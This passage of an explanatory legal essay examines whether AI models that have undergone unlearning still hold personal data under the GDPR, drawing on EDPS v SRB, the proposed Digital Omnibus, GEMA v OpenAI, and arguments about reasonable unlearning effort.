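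The company has to support a claim of anonymity with documents, ideally including its threat model and test results. The EDPB warns that passing a test is evidence only of resistance to the attacks in that test. Researchers face the same problem when an attack on an unlearned model fails, but under the GDPR the company bears the risk of this uncertainty. If a regulator cannot confirm that the anonymization measures were effective, it may conclude that the company has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance. If the company does show that its model is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies to running the model, even if the original training was unlawful.

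### Whose means count

EDPS v SRB concerned comments that the Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU body that deals with failing banks, collected from shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular, a failed bank. The SRB sent 1,104 of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, each with a random code that only the SRB could link to a name. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees EU institutions, argued that the comments were personal data no matter who held them, because the key to the codes existed. The EDPB intervened in support of the EDPS.

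In September 2025 the Court of Justice of the EU rejected that argument. If Deloitte could not identify the authors, even by cross-checking with other sources, the comments might not be personal data for Deloitte. They remained personal data for the SRB, which had a duty to tell people about the recipients whether or not Deloitte could identify the authors. The case arose under a separate regulation for EU institutions, but that regulation's wording on identification closely follows Recital 26 of the GDPR, and courts are supposed to interpret the two laws alike.

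Under this reasoning, "another person" means only someone who has, or may have, access to the means of identification. If a controller passes data to people who can identify the individuals, the data are personal for the recipients and "indirectly, for the controller". By analogy, a company that publishes a model can't rely on its own inability to extract personal data if people who download the model can extract it. The cases differ in that Deloitte could read the comments but lacked the names, whereas someone attacking a model usually knows the name and wants to learn a fact about that person.

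Commentators disagree about the judgment. *When data relate to us*, from the digital rights network EDRi, takes it to mean that identifiability depends on what anyone could reasonably do with the information, which is hard to reconcile with the finding about Deloitte. *EU Commission unveils Digital Omnibus*, from the law firm Arendt, describes data as personal only where the controller has actual means of identification, which leaves out the reasoning about passing data on. *EU Court of Justice clarifies the concept of personal data*, from Inside Privacy, fits the judgment better. It says the ruling helps recipients who cannot identify anyone but leaves the original controller's duties in place.

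The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus*, proposed in November 2025, would change the definition of personal data. Information would be personal for an organisation only if that organisation could identify the person by means reasonably likely to be used "by that entity", in the wording that Arendt quotes. A developer might then argue that the skills of people who download its model are irrelevant to its obligations. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, the EDPB and the EDPS objected that the change goes well beyond the Court's case law.

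The member states have also resisted the change. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that on 21 October 2026 the Council, which represents them, agreed a negotiating position that keeps the current definition and adds rules on pseudonymisation (replacing names with codes). Negotiations between the institutions cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Its members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by GDPR-OMNIBUS, a campaign site. In mid-November the German news site netzpolitik.org still described the GDPR changes as planned in *Digitaler Omnibus*, so the existing definition remains in force.

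### A fact that only an expert can recover

Suppose a company unlearns a woman's home address, and afterwards no prompt brings it out. An expert who has the model's parameters can still recover it with two days of work and $500 of rented computing. (The figures in this example are invented.)

If the company only offers the model through a website, its customers cannot mount this attack. But the test also covers means that the controller is reasonably likely to use, and the company's engineers have the parameters. Two days and $500 are hardly a disproportionate effort for an AI company. Besides showing that queries fail, the company would have to show that few employees can reach the parameters, that legal and technical safeguards stop them from extracting addresses, and that outsiders are unlikely to steal a copy. The EDPB accepts that restricted access and legal safeguards are relevant,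 and it allows different levels of testing for internal and public models. One regulator could reasonably find the remaining risk insignificant, although another might not.

If the company publishes the model, its position is much weaker. If a million people download it and one in 100,000 has both the skill and a reason to look for this woman, there are ten attackers. If each has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.1%. The cost of an attack is also likely to fall, and the company cannot recall the copies. If the cost halves every year, $500 becomes about $16 after five years. Technological development is one of the factors in Recital 26, so a regulator can take the expected fall in cost into account from the start.

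Most people's addresses would attract far fewer than ten skilled attackers. But the condition applies to any data subject, so the developer also has to consider cases such as a woman with a stalker.

The same published file might have a different legal status for different people. A shop that downloads the model to answer customers' emails could argue, by analogy with Deloitte, that it has no realistic way to extract the address and so holds no personal data. That argument is not very convincing when extraction costs $500 in computing plus two days of an expert's wages. It would be more convincing if the attack took a year and a specialist laboratory. The developer could not use the argument at all, because it gave the file to people who can extract the address.

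### Song lyrics and simple prompts

Extraction took much less effort in a German copyright case. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely upheld the claims of GEMA, a German collecting society for music, against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. GEMA had argued that OpenAI's chatbot reproduced large parts of the lyrics word for word in response to simple queries, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

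The judges also had to rule out coincidence. According to PwC's *LG München*, they compared the outputs with the lyrics in the training data and concluded that texts of this length and complexity could not have appeared by chance. An unlearning researcher would check this against a model retrained without the lyrics, though that is hardly necessary for long exact passages.

The court found that storing the lyrics in the model's parameters and reproducing them in its answers were separate infringements (summarised in CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*). The lyrics produced by simple prompts were therefore both evidence of a copy inside the model and an infringement in their own right. An output filter could block those answers but would leave the stored copy in place. On this point the ruling is closer to the strict definition of forgetting, under which a model must no longer hold the information.

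How much closer is unclear, because simple prompts were enough to reproduce the lyrics, so the judges did not need to decide whether lyrics that only an expert can recover also count as a copy. That question would arise if OpenAI made its model unlearn the lyrics and GEMA's engineers then extracted them from the parameters.

The ruling is not final. OpenAI decided to appeal, focusing on whether memorisation counts as reproduction, according to MLex's *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization' question*. Förster (2026), a German law professor, listed the appeal as pending in April 2026. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the EU Court of Justice may also settle some of the interpretive questions in a Hungarian case, C-250/25.

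### Reasonable effort by the developer

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court accepted that training data is hard to remove from a model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. Bogen and colleagues doubt that unlearning can fully satisfy such a requirement. They argue that removing data from a model and suppressing its outputs cannot substitute for each other.

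In their example, a developer removes a person's medical records and retrains the model. A user then types in the person's age and address, and the model infers an illness from what it learned about similar patients. The removal succeeded, but the model may still reveal the person's condition. If the complaint was that the company used the records without consent, suppressing the answer would not address it. Suppression can also conflict with deletion, because a filter that blocks someone's phone number may need to store the number.

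European law has accepted suppression before. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling in which the Court of Justice required Google to remove links from search results in the EU but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. The ruling allowed for some failures, since it required Google, where needed, to take measures that would "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from reaching the links through a search for the person's name.

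They recommend that judges and policymakers define reasonable best efforts at unlearning for each area of law. A developer that had removed the identified data and suppressed related outputs would then not face a massive fine if the model still produced something similar. The practical case for this is strong because few developers could retrain a large model for every deletion request within the legal deadline. California, for example, gives businesses 45 days to answer a request, extendable to 90.

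But "reasonable" refers here to the developer's effort, whereas in Recital 26 it refers to the means someone might use to identify a person. A developer can make every reasonable effort and still have a model that gives out a person's address to anyone who asks. Conversely, a model that reveals nothing by any reasonably likely means would pass the Recital 26 test even if its developer had made no special effort.

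The two ideas are compatible if the means available to attackers determine whether the model still contains personal data, and the developer's conduct influences only the penalty. The EDPB allows this, because regulators may choose measures proportionate to the circumstances. A company that had seriously attempted unlearning could then avoid a large fine but still have to fix the model.
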